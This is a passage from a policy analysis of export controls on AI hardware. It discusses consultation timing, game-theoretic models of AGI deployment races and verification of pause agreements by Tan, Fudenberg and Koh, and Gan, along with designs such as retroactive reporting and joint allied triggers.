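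Consulting the public after a surprise has begun would delay the control while harm grows. Suppose harm grows by 1 unit a month and early buying doubles that rate during the consultation. A two-month consultation would then add 4 units of harm, so it would be worthwhile only if it cut the control's cost of 10 units by more than 40%. Consulting on a draft years ahead avoids that harm, but buyers may learn from it what is coming.

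A sudden rule also gives allies little chance to object before it binds their companies. Firms in the five countries that the November rule added had three days to read it before it applied. Resentment among allies can make a rule less likely to last. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau dropped the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from partners and allies as well as industry.

Imposing controls quickly in one country also does not stop a rush to buy if other countries keep selling. For example, Chinese firms could keep buying Dutch immersion lithography machines long after the American rules of October 2022.

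### Races in which waiting has no value

The option models described earlier have a single decision-maker, who loses nothing to a rival by waiting. Option games add a rival, and if whoever moves first gets most of the benefit, the fear that the rival will move first can remove the value of waiting.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Two countries race to deploy it. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the country that comes second gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. The expected payoffs are:

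- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A country would rather lead than follow when *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π]. The harm from the catastrophe does not appear in this condition because the follower suffers it too.

Suppose *I* is 10, π is 80%, *D* is 100 and the follower gets nothing. Each country then prefers to lead once *V* is above 12.5, but the leader expects a gain only if *V* is above 37.5, and the two countries together gain only above 62.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both countries rush to deploy a system that they expect to lose from. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. If *D* doubles, the top rises to 62.5 while the bottom stays at 12.5. Tan proposes either charging the leader 2*D* for an unsafe deployment, which no country could pay if *D* were global ruin, or guaranteeing the follower a share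 of the prize, which would have to be 40% in this example.

The result assumes that the rival will certainly deploy, so it compares only leading with following. If the rival would also hold back, waiting avoids the catastrophe and *D* matters again. Tan acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable before a race begins if the damage from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

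Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see the other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and at high risk only restraint is. A firm that pauses can resume if its rival pushes ahead, whereas in Tan's model the first deployment ends the game. Restraint is harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

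New hardware is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case, because a developer would adopt it over months or years and its rivals could react. But a Chinese developer has good reason to hide a working photonic machine from American regulators. The developer may also adopt the machine before it is reliable if a control seems likely to cut off the parts. Tan's reasoning fits that decision better, because the developer might otherwise never get to adopt the machine.

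### When compute growth shortens the time to respond

Rival states might agree to restrain themselves. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI if either might secretly break it. In the scenario, the leader is six months ahead, and a follower that cheats would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes and must rely more on its own research.

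During the pause, both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months, so a program that starts cheating later advances faster. The gap in AI capability stays the same, but the other country has less time to notice and respond.

In Gan's model, inspectors find a secret program at an average rate of *m* per month, so the probability of catching it within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. A country gains nothing by cheating if *m* is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, or about 0.383/*w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. No value of *m* satisfies both limits if *w* is below 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

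| Month of the pause | Time to catch up (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24 each country would do better to race, for a payoff of 1, than to pay for enough monitoring.

The 18.9-month date is illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without data. The example also assumes that a country can restart its program immediately and that the follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a paused leader. A two-month delay in restarting brings the date forward to month 10.9. Halving the monitoring cost delays it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, no agreement would hold at the original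 monitoring cost. The central result, that the time to respond shrinks, is more secure than any of these dates, but it holds only if computing power keeps growing during the pause.

A hardware surprise would speed up that growth. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, Gan's agreement would last only until month 10.9, and inspectors who count ordinary chips might miss the new ones. Hardware controls have the opposite effect, but a modest one. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. If the leader instead halves the rate at which its ideas leak, the catch-up time rises to 14.9 months.

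A regulator's lead time can go out of date in the same way. In Gan's example, a promise to detect cheating within a year is good enough when the pause begins, but is too slow a year later because catching up then takes less than nine months. A prepared control that was fast enough when officials drafted it may be too slow once a rival has more factories or better machines.

### Preparing without starting a rush

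Regulators want to act before buyers do, companies want notice and a say in the details, and allies want to decide for themselves. No design fully satisfies all three, but some compromises are possible.

Officials could keep a draft rule secret while letting a few technical advisers with security clearances review it. Companies would lose the public hearing, but the review would give them some protection against badly written definitions. If the chance of a surprise is 5% and a public draft would cause an extra loss of 4, preparing a public draft would be worse than waiting. Preparing a secret draft would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of a leak was below about 62%.

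A government can keep a threshold private without leaving companies guessing if it publishes the principles behind it. For example, it could announce that it will control any hardware that can train frontier models but falls outside the existing rules. A photonics company could then judge whether its products were likely to be controlled without knowing the exact threshold. Too much vagueness could still lead suppliers to avoid lawful customers. Publishing a lower limit, below which products stay uncontrolled for two years, would reassure them.

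Retroactive reporting would make it less rewarding to stockpile equipment before a control starts. Once the control began, sellers would have to report their shipments from the previous two years, so officials would know where the equipment went and could restrict parts and servicing. If the government announced this duty in advance, companies could keep the necessary records, and buyers would know that early orders would not stay hidden. Sellers are more likely to accept the duty if the government promises not to punish sales that were legal at the time. The November 2026 rule is a cautionary example, because Morrison Foerster considers some of its statements about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements contestable.

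Joint triggers would address the delay between one country's controls and the next's. Allies would agree on the evidence that justifies a control, then act on the same day, each under its own law. Chinese buyers could not turn to suppliers in a country that had yet to act, and no ally's companies would gain at another's expense. The MATCH Act partly follows this approach. The United States could lift its extra controls on an ally with matching rules, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own. To meet Šefčovič's objection, the allies would have to choose the trigger together, and it would have to bind Washington too. The Dutch would gain little from agreeing on a threshold if the United States could still impose its own controls 150 days later.
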